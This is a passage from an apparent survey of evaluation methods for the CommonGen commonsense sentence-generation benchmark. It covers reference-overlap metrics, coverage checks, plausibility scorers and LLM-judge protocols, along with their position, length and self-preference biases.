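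Other evidence suggests that it did not. In a later USC INK Lab table, GPT-4 won or tied against human sentences about 50 percent of the time. Its sentences averaged about 14 words, compared with 13 for people, so length was probably only a small part of its disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues found that training on CommonGen's captions made several models' sentences worse in GPT-4o's judgment, which also fits this explanation. Such training can bring a model closer to the references without making its sentences better.

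Vedantam and colleagues had noted the underlying problem ten years earlier: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." They designed CIDEr to measure how human-like a caption is. To test it, they asked people which of two captions was more similar to a third, written by a person, rather than which was better. A metric can measure human-likeness well and still give a low score to a good sentence that few people would have written.

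### BERTScore and other learned metrics

BERTScore is designed to match different wordings that have the same meaning. It uses BERT, the language model that had beaten the SWAG test, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. *Dog* and *canine* get similar lists, while *train* gets different ones in sentences about railways and about exercise. BERTScore pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Pairing each reference word with the most similar output word gives the recall, and the metric combines the two into an F-score.

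Lin and colleagues tried BERTScore on CommonGen and rejected it. They found that it gave too much weight to the meanings of individual words and too little to how the words depend on each other, and that it correlated poorly with the students' judgments, though they don't report the figure. In the frisbee example, for instance, every word in the swapped sentence has an identical partner in the reference, so BERTScore can detect that the dog and the boy have changed places only through the influence of context on the numbers.

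González-Chávez and colleagues later found a different weakness. They took human captions for 5,000 images and made worse versions by replacing 25 or 50 percent of the words with random ones. They also paired each image with a caption from another image. A good metric would score the original captions highest, the altered ones next and the unrelated ones lowest. BERTScore rated the unrelated captions above those with half their words replaced. The researchers suggest that it gives higher scores to well-written sentences even when the content is wrong.

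The test is harsh because a caption with half its words replaced is often gibberish. But the error matters for CommonGen, where current models nearly always write fluently and the difficult question is whether the scene makes sense.

In the same study, CLIPScore separated the sets better. It uses a network trained on 400 million images and their descriptions to measure how well a caption fits a picture. CommonGen doesn't supply pictures, so the basic form of CLIPScore can't score its sentences.

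BERTScore also tends to give systems very similar scores. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Korean Generative Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) compared six systems on a Korean version of CommonGen. Their multilingual BERTScores ranged only from 86.36 to 87.41, while their BLEU-4 scores ranged from 25.55 to 31.63. A narrow range makes small random variation more likely to change the ranking, though it is not a fault if the differences are reliable.

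The six systems were three models, each with and without added knowledge about everyday events. With this knowledge, METEOR rose by 2.7 to 6.5 points for all three models. BLEU-4 rose by about one point for one model and fell by about four and six points for the other two. The multilingual BERTScore fell slightly for all three.

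## Checking required words and plausibility

Some scores don't use reference sentences, so a good sentence doesn't lose points for describing an unexpected scene. The simplest of these scores measure coverage, which is the share of required words that appear in the sentence. Others try to estimate how plausible the sentence is.

### How a program looks for the words

The program first reduces every word in the output to its dictionary form, a step called lemmatization. *Caught* becomes *catch*, *thrown* becomes *throw* and *dogs* becomes *dog*. It then looks for each concept in the resulting list, so a sentence about a dog that caught a thrown frisbee covers all four concepts in the set *dog, frisbee, catch, throw*.

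A stricter check also requires each concept to appear as the right part of speech. AllenAI's *CommonGen-Lite*, a smaller version of the test for prompted models, labels each concept as a noun or a verb, and a program labels the words of the output in the same way. In one item, *pile* is a noun, but Llama 2 7B wrote about a man "piling up" hats, so its sentence passed the coverage check but failed the stricter one. One version of GPT-4 used all the concepts in 97.44 percent of its outputs, but used them all as the right part of speech in only 91.78 percent.

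Both checks depend on software that analyses grammar, and some of its decisions are debatable. For the concepts *demonstrate*, *machine*, *sew* and *use*, another version of GPT-4 wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine by making a small pouch." The model judge rated this above the human sentence, but it failed the coverage check. The missing concept must be *sew*, because the other three are there. The software presumably treats *sewing* in *sewing machine* as a noun whose dictionary form is *sewing*. A similar sentence that ended "by sewing a piece of fabric" passed.

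A strict marker could defend this result because the input asks for the verb *sew*, and the name of a machine is not an action. A lenient marker could argue that the task allows any inflected form and that the tailor is obviously sewing. The software follows neither policy consistently. It rejected "knitted hat" as a use of *knit* but accepted "suspended rope" as a use of *suspend*, although both phrases use a participle to describe a noun.

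Searching for the letters of each concept would cause different errors, such as finding *use* in *house*. Chen and Wan (2023) give a borderline case in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*. Asked to use *fall* and *snow*, among other words, GPT-4 wrote about children jumping into a pile of snow after a heavy snowfall, so *fall* appeared only as part of *snowfall*.

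Models also make the opposite mistake and split compound words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, found that GPT-4 split 42 percent of the compounds they gave it. One model told to use *courthouse* wrote about a basketball court beside a player's house. A coverage check correctly fails that sentence, because splitting the word removed the intended meaning.

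### Two definitions of coverage

Researchers use *coverage* for two different measures. Lin and colleagues use it for the average share of the given concepts that appear in each output. In the later evaluation by AllenAI and USC INK Lab, it is the share of outputs that contain all the given concepts.

| Invented system | Its 100 sentences | Average share of concepts | Outputs with all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
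| A | Every sentence omits one concept | 75% | 0% |
| B | 75 sentences use all four concepts and 25 use none | 75% | 75% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. If a model includes each concept with probability m, independently of the others, it will include all k concepts with probability

mᵏ

Chen and Wan measured both kinds of coverage on the same CommonGen outputs. Falcon-7B included 87.27 percent of the concepts on average. For CommonGen's mix of four- and five-concept sets, the formula predicts that about 54 percent of the model's sentences would include every concept, and 55.34 percent did. GPT-4's two figures were closer together, at 99.33 and 97.26 percent, so the choice of definition matters most for weaker models.

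Confusing the two definitions of coverage can hide real progress. BART's 97.35 percent in 2020 was the average share of required concepts that its sentences used, and the formula suggests that only about 89 percent of those sentences used every concept. The 97.44 percent that AllenAI reports for GPT-4 is the share of sentences that used every concept.

Even studies that use the same definition can report different results. Chen and Wan found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model used every concept in 84.17 percent of its CommonGen sentences, while Li and colleagues report 55 percent. The teams used different prompts and different settings for choosing the next word, and their matching programs may also have differed.

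Longer lists are much harder. Li and colleagues drew words at random from CommonGen's vocabulary and found that GPT-3.5 used all of them 98 percent of the time when there were three, but only 13 percent when there were 15. If its success rate for each word had stayed the same, it would have used all 15 about 90 percent of the time. Random words rarely fit into one scene, which may partly explain the drop.

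### Using every word without making sense

A system can pass the coverage check without describing anything. "My favorite words are dog, frisbee, catch and throw" contains all four concepts, and the same pattern works for any other list. Code can also add a missing word. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple procedure for getting "amazing" into a 30-token text. If the word has not appeared in the first 29 tokens, the program inserts it as the last.

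ConstLeven, one of the systems that Lin and colleagues tested in 2020, shows the same problem in a real model. It writes by repeatedly editing a draft, with the required words as a constraint. On average, it used 94.51 percent of the required words, nearly as many as T5-Large, but its SPICE score was only 20.05. T5-Base scored almost the same on SPICE, 19.87, while using just 76.67 percent of the words. Lin and colleagues observed that ConstLeven tended to combine frequent patterns into nonsense that contained every required word.

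Lin and colleagues also tried forcing the required words into the output of stronger models without changing the models themselves. These models normally used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step and extends them. Lin and colleagues used dynamic beam allocation, a method from machine translation that reserves some places in the beam for partial sentences containing more of the required words, even if they are less probable.

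| Model | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 31.96 → 18.7 | 15.13 → 8.62 | 28.86 → 24.3 | 95.29 → 83.98 |
| BART | 29.01 → 19.1 | 13.98 → 9.82 | 28.00 → 25.1 | 97.35 → 84.78 |
| GPT-2 | 23.73 → 20.6 | 12.19 → 10.85 | 23.57 → 26.8 | 79.09 → 79.51 |
| T5-Base | 18.54 → 16.0 | 9.40 → 9.31 | 19.87 → 21.3 | 76.67 → 76.81 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the method harmed all four models. BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr fell for all of them, but SPICE rose for GPT-2 and T5-Base. A method designed to force the required words into a sentence should bring coverage close to 100 percent, yet coverage fell by more than 11 points for the two best models and hardly changed for the others. The method probably did not work as intended here, so the experiment is weak evidence that forcing words in makes sentences worse.

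### Ordered CommonGen

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, required models to use the concepts in a set order. They arranged each of the 192 four-concept sets in CommonGen-Lite in all 24 possible orders, which gave 4,608 ordered lists. They put each list into six differently worded instructions and gave the resulting 27,648 prompts to 36 models. Each instruction asked for a sentence with the words "in the specified order". For comparison, they also ran the prompts without that phrase.

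| Model | All words, any order | All words, requested order | Order followed when all words present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.91% | 74.44% | 75.26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.25% | 66.79% | 68.68% |
| GPT-4o | 96.70% | 53.34% | 55.16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.17% | 50.26% | 51.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.82% | 17.22% | 27.86% |

The last column is the middle score divided by the first. Sakai and colleagues define the first score as an average share of concepts, but elsewhere they interpret it as the share of sentences that contain all the concepts. The table uses the second interpretation, which also fits the division.

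Most of the larger models nearly always used all the words, but even the best, Llama 3.1 405B, followed the requested order only about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt left out the phrase about order, it produced a complete sentence in the listed order only 19 percent of the time.

The order of the given words made little difference to what some models wrote. Given *dock*, *dog*, *jump* and *water*, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 arrangements of the words in one prompt. This is a good CommonGen sentence, but it matches only one of the 24 orders.

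This is why a low score on Ordered CommonGen is poor evidence of weak common sense. Gemma's sentence describes an ordinary event, and following some of the other orders would have required a more awkward sentence or a stranger scene. Sakai and colleagues say their main concern is whether models follow instructions. They estimated sentence quality using perplexity under GPT-2 XL, which measures how predictable the wording is, and did not use human ratings or a model judge.

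A high score is also poor evidence of common sense. In another experiment, they added an example to the prompt in which the answer was "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model that copied this pattern would get full marks for coverage and order. Llama 3.1 405B's score for using all the words in the requested order rose from 74.44 to 87.79 percent. Most of the other models' scores fell, often because they kept writing natural sentences.

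The task does require some skill in composition, because a model has to write a grammatical and ideally sensible sentence using the words in an order it would not have chosen. For each of the 4,608 lists, at least one of the 36 models wrote a sentence that passed the program's check, so by that measure no order was impossible. Sakai and colleagues cite linguistic theory to argue that people can write a sentence for any order. Testing people on the task would show how often their sentences also make sense.

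The 75 percent figure is also a poor guide to newer models. In a smaller test with one of the six instructions, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, used all the words in the requested order 84.70 percent of the time, compared with 43.27 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

### Likely sentences and plausible scenes

Researchers have also tried to score plausibility itself without references. The simplest method is to have a language model calculate how probable the sentence is. Perplexity is one version of this, and equals

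e^(−L)

where L is the average log-probability per token that some testers use to score multiple-choice options. The method assumes that people write about things that happen more often than about things that don't, so a sensible sentence should be more probable than an absurd one.

Language models can often identify clearly implausible sentences. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models usually rated possible events as more likely than impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less reliable at comparing likely events with unlikely ones, such as a boy tutoring his nanny.

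Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, showed that the method can fail even on impossible events. They compared pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a car being given a parking ticket by "the explorer" or by "the brake". An explorer is unlikely to give out parking tickets and a brake cannot, but "brake" is closely related to cars. When the possible sentence contained an unrelated word and the impossible one a related word, every model gave a higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones.

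Michaelov and colleagues chose these pairs to make relatedness misleading, so their results don't measure the error rate on ordinary text. But the problem is especially relevant to CommonGen, because the words in a concept-set are usually related. *Dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* are related whether a sentence says that the girl throws the frisbee or that she throws the dog.

Because people rarely write down everyday facts, a language model may underestimate how plausible they are and overestimate the plausibility of unusual ones. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, point out that few writers state that penguins are black, while "black sheep" is a common phrase. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability. "A borzoi catches a frisbee" is less probable than "A dog catches a frisbee" because *borzoi* is a rare word, although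 the scene is just as possible.

Asking people to rate how likely an event is also misses some distinctions that they make easily. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

### Models trained to judge plausibility

Another approach is to train a model to judge plausibility. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned part of a T5 model on about seven million true and false statements. Most came from two collections of everyday facts, where a program made false versions by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random one. Others came from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. A program combined each multiple-choice question with each of its options, then labelled the statement with the correct option true and the others false.

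Vera converts a statement into a single number, z, and then into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

Vera classifies a statement as true if its score is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues chose T after training to calibrate the scores, so that about 80 percent of statements with a score of 0.8 should be true.

Vera chose correctly 85.51 percent of the time on benchmarks whose training data it had seen, compared with 79.50 percent for Flan-T5, the best of the other models. It scored 81.65 and 83.37 percent on two groups of unseen benchmarks, about four points above Flan-T5 on both. It also beat GPT-4, but Liu and colleagues note that they may have underestimated GPT-4 because they could not see its probabilities.

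They then collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported in ChatGPT's answers, and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera's results work out to 20 errors detected and two corrected statements wrongly rejected. One error it missed was the claim that a triangle can have a diagonal, which it scored at 0.80. The test gives only a rough idea of how Vera would do on ordinary text, because it uses so few errors, all striking enough for people to report.

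Vera is also an imperfect fit for CommonGen. Liu and colleagues designed it for statements that are objectively true or false, such as "A three-dimensional cube has six faces." A sentence about a girl and her dog makes no general claim and can only be more or less plausible. Vera's score expresses confidence, so 0.6 means the model is unsure, not that the scene is fairly common. Liu and colleagues add that paraphrases and negations can disrupt its judgments, which is a serious weakness in a tool for scoring freely worded sentences.

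Later work has tried to make such judgments more precise. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) trains estimators on sentences with key words replaced, so the estimators learn which words make a statement implausible. It reports a 3.07 percent improvement over the best earlier methods across nine datasets.

Cui and colleagues' method, ComPaSS, needs no extra training. It rates a detail as more plausible the less it changes a sentence's meaning. For example, it compares "There is a penguin" with "There is a black penguin" by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, as SentenceBERT does. Adding *black* should change the meaning very little, because readers already imagine a penguin that way, while *green* should change it more.

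On a test of the colours of common objects, ComPaSS's rankings correlated at 0.59 with human data when it used a version of the language model Mistral. Vera also reached 0.59, while Mistral's sentence probabilities reached 0.51. A model trained on both images and text did best, at 0.63, probably because pictures show colours that writers leave out. On open questions about everyday situations, ComPaSS with Mistral scored 0.49 and the probabilities scored 0.48, but the difference is too small to mean much because the test had only 55 questions.

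ComPaSS can compare possible answers to the same question because each adds a detail to the same starting sentence. A CommonGen sentence isn't built from a starting sentence. In a sentence like "A girl throws her dog and a frisbee catches it," the mistake is in how the parts of the scene fit together, so removing one detail would not isolate it.

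## Asking a language model which sentence is better

Researchers can also show a language model, called a model judge, two sentences for the same words and ask which is better. Because the judge evaluates the whole scene, it can reject a girl throwing her dog and accept a sensible scene that none of the human writers thought of.

Ai2's *CommonGen-Eval* (2024) applied this method to CommonGen. USC INK Lab now puts the results at the top of its leaderboard page and no longer maintains the older ranking by SPICE.

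### The CommonGen-Eval procedure

The procedure uses CommonGen-Lite, which has 400 concept-sets and 900 human sentences. Each system gets a prompt to write a short, simple sentence about a common scene in daily life, using all the given words naturally. The prompt includes two worked examples, one about a dog catching a frisbee and one about a girl picking apples. Ai2's sample script sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the system always picks the most probable next token.

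The judge is GPT-4 Turbo, in its version of November 2023. It receives the concepts and two sentences labelled "Model A" and "Model B", although a person wrote one of them. It has to decide which sentence describes the more natural and common scene, and it receives four rules:

- A better sentence describes a common scene in daily life and uses all the concepts naturally.
- The judge should prefer sentences that use every concept as the right part of speech.
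- If both sentences describe the same scene, the judge should prefer the simpler and shorter one.
- If both are equally good or bad, the judge should answer "tie".

The judge's verdicts give each system a win-or-tie rate. The published rates are consistent with 900 comparisons, one for each human sentence. For example, 50.44 percent is 454 out of 900. A concept-set with three human sentences therefore counts three times as much as a set with one.

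The overall score multiplies the win-or-tie rate by the shares of outputs that pass the coverage and part-of-speech checks:

overall = coverage × part of speech × win-or-tie rate

For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, this gives 0.9744 × 0.9178 × 0.5044 = 0.451. The table shows the results that USC INK Lab lists, in percent. The last column is a recalculation without coverage.

| System | Average words | Coverage | Part of speech | Win or tie | Overall | Without coverage |
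|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.13 | 97.44 | 91.78 | 50.44 | 45.11 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.90 | 96.33 | 90.11 | 50.78 | 44.08 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.76 | 92.11 | 83.00 | 49.78 | 38.06 | 41.3 |
| Yi-34B | 13.45 | 80.11 | 75.11 | 39.44 | 23.73 | 29.6 |
| Pallas-0.5 | 14.83 | 86.67 | 79.56 | 32.22 | 22.22 | 25.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.02 | 85.89 | 79.56 | 27.44 | 18.75 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 17.89 | 88.78 | 80.11 | 23.00 | 16.36 | 18.4 |
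| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.15 | 84.11 | 73.33 | 17.89 | 11.03 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.06 | 88.56 | 76.44 | 15.44 | 10.45 | 11.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 15.76 | 82.44 | 72.78 | 16.89 | 10.13 | 12.3 |
| Yi-6B | 13.32 | 71.67 | 63.56 | 22.11 | 10.07 | 14.1 |

### One missing word can count three times

A sentence that omits a concept fails both the coverage check and the part-of-speech check, which requires every concept to be present. Under the judge's rules, the omission is also a reason to prefer the human sentence. Suppose a system writes as well as people do, except that it leaves out a concept in 10 percent of its sentences and loses all of those comparisons. Its win-or-tie rate falls from 50 to 45 percent, and its overall score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.36. If the omission counted only once, the score would be 0.45.

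Multiplying the overall score by coverage adds no new requirement, because every sentence that passes the part-of-speech check has already passed the coverage check. But it does change the ranking. Yi-6B, which often leaves words out, finishes last of the eleven systems and would be eighth without the coverage factor.

The judge doesn't always apply the penalty. AllenAI published sentences from ten systems for four concept-sets, including the one about the sewing machine. Yi-34B's sentence for that set, "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine," fails the coverage check because the program doesn't count the *sewing* in *sewing machine* as a form of *sew*. The judge still preferred it to the human sentence, in which a woman uses the machine to demonstrate how well she can sew. GPT-4's sentence also said that the instructor was sewing a piece of fabric, so it passed the check,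 but it lost to the human sentence. The judge may have accepted *sewing machine* as a use of *sew*, or given more weight to the scene than to the missing word.

The product also doesn't show whether the same sentences pass all the checks. Two systems could each use every word correctly in half their sentences and win half their comparisons, and they would get the same overall score even if the first system's correct sentences all won and the second's all lost. Half of the first system's sentences would then be good on both counts, but none of the second's would be. For Yi-34B, the share of comparisons in which its sentence both used the words correctly and won or tied could be anywhere from 15 to 39 percent. A program could count those cases, since it has both results for each sentence.

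In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues changed the formula to coverage multiplied by the win-or-tie rate. They left part of speech out of both the formula and the judge's rules, so a missing word can count twice instead of three times.

### Ties and the human score

If a system is exactly as good as the human writers, it should win as often as it loses. Let t be the share of ties. The system then wins (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, and its win-or-tie rate is

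(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

A rate of 50 percent therefore means equality only if there are no ties. With 20 percent ties, an equal system would score 60.

GPT-4 won or tied 454 comparisons and lost 446. If more than eight of the 454 were ties, it lost more often than it won. The leaderboard doesn't list ties separately, but none of the 40 verdicts in AllenAI's examples is a tie. This suggests that the judge rarely gave that answer, though the examples cover only four concept-sets, too few to establish this. Counting each tie as half a win would solve the problem, because a system as good as its opponent would then score 50 percent however many ties there were.

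*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules with GPT-4o as the judge. It defends counting ties in full on the grounds that the human sentences are a strong upper bound that systems can't consistently beat. This is a reason to give some credit for matching a person, but a score of 50 percent still doesn't mean that the system writes as well as people do.

The leaderboard's two human scores are based on assumed win-or-tie rates, not measured ones. Ai2 assumes a rate of 100 percent for the upper bound and 50 percent for the lower bound, then multiplies each by the human results for coverage and part of speech to get overall scores of 97.13 and 48.57. GPT-4's score of 45.11 is less than half of the upper bound but 93 percent of the lower bound. Ai2's page for the dataset lists only the upper bound, which makes the gap between GPT-4 and people look much larger than the lower bound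 would.

The researchers could have measured the human rate by having the judge compare human sentences with each other, since CommonGen-Lite has more than two per concept-set on average. The result would have included the judge's actual share of ties and given the systems a fair target.

### The preference for short sentences

The rule about length suits the task, which asks for a short and simple sentence, but it also means that a sensible sentence can lose. For the concepts *ceiling*, *climb*, *gym*, *rope* and *suspend*, the human sentence was "The boys climbed the rope suspended from the gym ceiling." GPT-4 wrote "In the gym, a man climbs a rope that is suspended from the ceiling." The scenes are practically the same, but GPT-4 used 14 words and the person used ten, so GPT-4 lost under the rule. The other nine systems in the example lost too, some of them with equally ordinary scenes.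 A win-or-tie rate of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of a system's sentences made no sense.

Longer sentences lost more often across AllenAI's examples. The six winning sentences averaged 11.5 words and the 34 losing ones averaged about 17. No winner had more than 14 words.

The leaderboard shows the same tendency. Across its eleven systems, the correlation between average length and win-or-tie rate is about −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. With so few systems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to just above zero. Length also can't explain all the differences between systems. GPT-4 Turbo and Pallas-0.5 wrote sentences of nearly equal average length, but their rates were 51 and 32 percent, and Yi-6B wrote short sentences and usually lost. Some weak models may write long sentences as well as make mistakes, which would produce a correlation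 even if the judge ignored length.

Other verdicts are hard to explain by any of the rules. In one human sentence, a woman sits on a pile of rocks and knits a hat. In GPT-4's sentence, a woman sits on a rock and knits, with a pile of yarn beside her. The judge chose the human sentence, even though knitters are more likely to have yarn nearby than to sit on a pile of rocks. The rule about length shouldn't apply either, because the scenes differ. GPT-4's sentence may have lost because people seldom say "a pile of yarn", but we can't check this because the judge gave no reasons.

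In another example, the concepts were *car*, *drive*, *road* and *water*, and the human sentence was about a man driving slowly because of water on the road. GPT-3.5's "I drive my car on the road next to the water" beat it. Vicuna's "The car drives on the road by the water" lost, although it describes much the same scene in two fewer words. Vicuna's sentence doesn't mention a driver, but neither does Yi-34B's sentence about a car splashing through puddles, which won.

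### How often the judge agrees with people

To check GPT-4o as a judge, Zhang and colleagues gave people 50 randomly chosen examples and the same instructions GPT-4o had received. On average, the people's judgments matched GPT-4o's on 81.6 percent of the examples.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

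Kappa is 0 if two markers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.648, which implies a chance agreement of about 48 percent. Two markers would have a similar chance agreement if they chose each sentence about equally often and rarely called a tie.

This is good agreement for single sentences, but with only 50 examples, the 95 percent margin is roughly 11 points either way. The study also doesn't report how often the people agreed with each other, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o marked worse than another person would have. And because the people had the same rules as GPT-4o, including the preference for short sentences, the check shows that GPT-4o applies those rules much as people do, but not that people without the rules would choose the same sentences.

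Random errors at a rate of 18 percent would push every system's score towards 50 percent. Ignoring ties, a system that people preferred 30 percent of the time would score 0.30 × 0.816 + 0.70 × 0.184, or about 37 percent. The systems would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would shrink by more than a third. Errors that consistently favour one kind of sentence are more serious, because they can change the order.

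Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human or objectively correct labels on three general benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human experts 83.2 percent of the time, close to the CommonGen figure, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.451. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the percentage excludes pairs that the experts called ties and kappa apparently includes them. The percentage may therefore be high partly because it omits the hardest pairs.

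GPT-4o ranked eighth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 18th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize objectively correct answers. A judge's performance on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another, so the 50 CommonGen examples are more relevant to CommonGen than the thousands of chatbot comparisons.

### Position

A judge may favour a sentence because of where it appears in the prompt. To detect this, researchers show each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks "A" both times, it has chosen a different sentence each time.

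*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as judges of paired summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed which one they preferred in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so when the researchers moved the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning, three of the four switched from favouring the second summary to favouring the first.

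These summaries were very similar in content, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't see a difference in quality. The same could happen with CommonGen, where comparisons often involve two acceptable sentences about similar scenes. CommonGen-Eval does allow ties. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties and having the judge assess each criterion before the final verdict together reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

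Position matters less for some judges. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o's share of verdicts for the first answer was 4.5 points away from an even split, compared with 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If GPT-4o always saw the human sentence in the same position, a bias of 4.5 points would be larger than the differences between the top three systems on the CommonGen leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both shuffled the order, which prevents the bias from consistently helping either side but doesn't remove the errors from individual verdicts.

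Repeating the same comparisons does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always answered "A" would give the same verdicts every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts as before, yet these two models had the strongest position biases of all.

Running each comparison in both orders is better, but it can inflate the success rate when ties count as successes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) record a tie when the two runs produce different winners. If CommonGen-Eval adopted this rule and 30 percent of verdicts changed with the order, a system as good as people would have a win-or-tie rate of 65 percent.

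### Length

Researchers often warn that model judges favour long answers. In the study of summaries, the longer summary won about 74 percent of the decided pairs. Zarei and colleagues then made the systems rewrite their summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, and the figure dropped to 57 percent. Some of the difference may not be bias, since a longer summary can contain more of the article.

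Norman and colleagues found almost no such tendency. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. They used one set of instructions and tested the judges on chatbot answers instead of summaries, and either difference could explain the contrast.

Zhang and colleagues kept a rule favouring short sentences in the CommonGen judge's instructions, partly to counteract the bias towards long ones. The leaderboard suggests that the rule outweighs the bias, so a system could probably raise its score by writing shorter sentences, even if its knowledge of everyday life stayed the same.

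### Judges that assess their own sentences

GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and one of the systems being judged in CommonGen-Eval. It had the highest win-or-tie rate, and the next two systems also came from OpenAI. But its lead over GPT-4 was only three comparisons out of 900, and all three models probably wrote better sentences than the others in the table. As *Play Favorites* (2025) explains, a judge that gives its own outputs high scores isn't necessarily biased, because the other models' outputs may be worse.

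Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed. They had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, they calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answers more favourably. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Identifying the author of each answer slightly weakened the effect.

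The bias can also appear when the criteria are objective. Pombal and colleagues used instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer broke such an instruction, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they or a related model had written it. The bias was considerably worse when judges compared two answers, as they do in CommonGen-Eval, than when they assessed one at a time. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

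Not every study finds self-preference. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the one judge that assessed its own summaries didn't favour them more than the other judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models make selections but write no text, and self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selections they were seeing. This suggests that judges respond to a familiar writing style. A 14-word CommonGen sentence has less room for style than a medical answer, so the effect may be smaller there, but these studies didn't test that.

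Every comparison in CommonGen is between a system and a person, so a general preference for machine-written text would raise all the systems' rates and make them look closer to people than they are, even if their order stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which judges tended to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. In CommonGen-Eval, any such bias was too weak to stop eight of the eleven systems from losing at least 60 percent of their comparisons.

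### Compared with people and with overlap metrics

The judge's main advantage over human markers is its price. At 20 seconds each, 900 comparisons would take a person five hours. With a prompt of about 300 tokens per comparison, the judge would read 270,000 tokens. Norman and colleagues list GPT-4o's price in April 2026 as $2.50 per million input tokens, so the input for the whole test would cost about 70 cents. Researchers still need human markers to check how far they can trust the judge, and they need to repeat the check when they change the judge or its instructions.

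The judge is more likely than overlap metrics to recognize a good sentence that differs from the references, which probably helps explain why GPT-4 did so much better here than on SPICE. That difference doesn't show how much more accurate the judge is. The 81.6 percent agreement is for individual sentences, while SPICE's 0.94 correlation with the graduate students' judgments is for the ranking of six systems. A fair test would apply both methods to the same sentences and compare the results with human choices.

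The judge still depends on a human sentence, which arguably brings back part of the old problem. A system's result depends on which human sentence it is compared with, and some of CommonGen's references are poor. Zhang and colleagues reply that the comparison makes the evaluation more robust because so many different sentences are valid. The human sentence gives the judge something definite to compare with, and the system doesn't have to describe the same scene.

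Scores without an anchor can cluster in a narrow range, which makes good systems hard to tell apart. In *Play Favorites*, judges scored the models' answers individually, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A comparison forces the judge to look for a difference, though the difference between two good sentences may be trivial.

A human sentence used as an anchor can also set a low bar. If it is a fragment, almost any complete sentence will win, and if both sentences are absurd, one can still win by being less absurd. Averaging over hundreds of references evens out such cases, but the general standard is still set by paid workers who wrote quickly.

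Recent models have reached that standard. With GPT-4o as judge, Lyu and colleagues report win-or-tie rates of 67.34 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 53.02 percent for GPT-4o itself and 41.96 percent for a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. If DeepSeek had only equalled people, about 35 percent of its comparisons would have to be ties, so the judge probably did prefer its sentences. Gemini's low rate is harder to interpret, because its sentences may have been less sensible, or just longer or less like the ordinary scenes that the instructions favour.

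## Matching free answers to a known list of right ones

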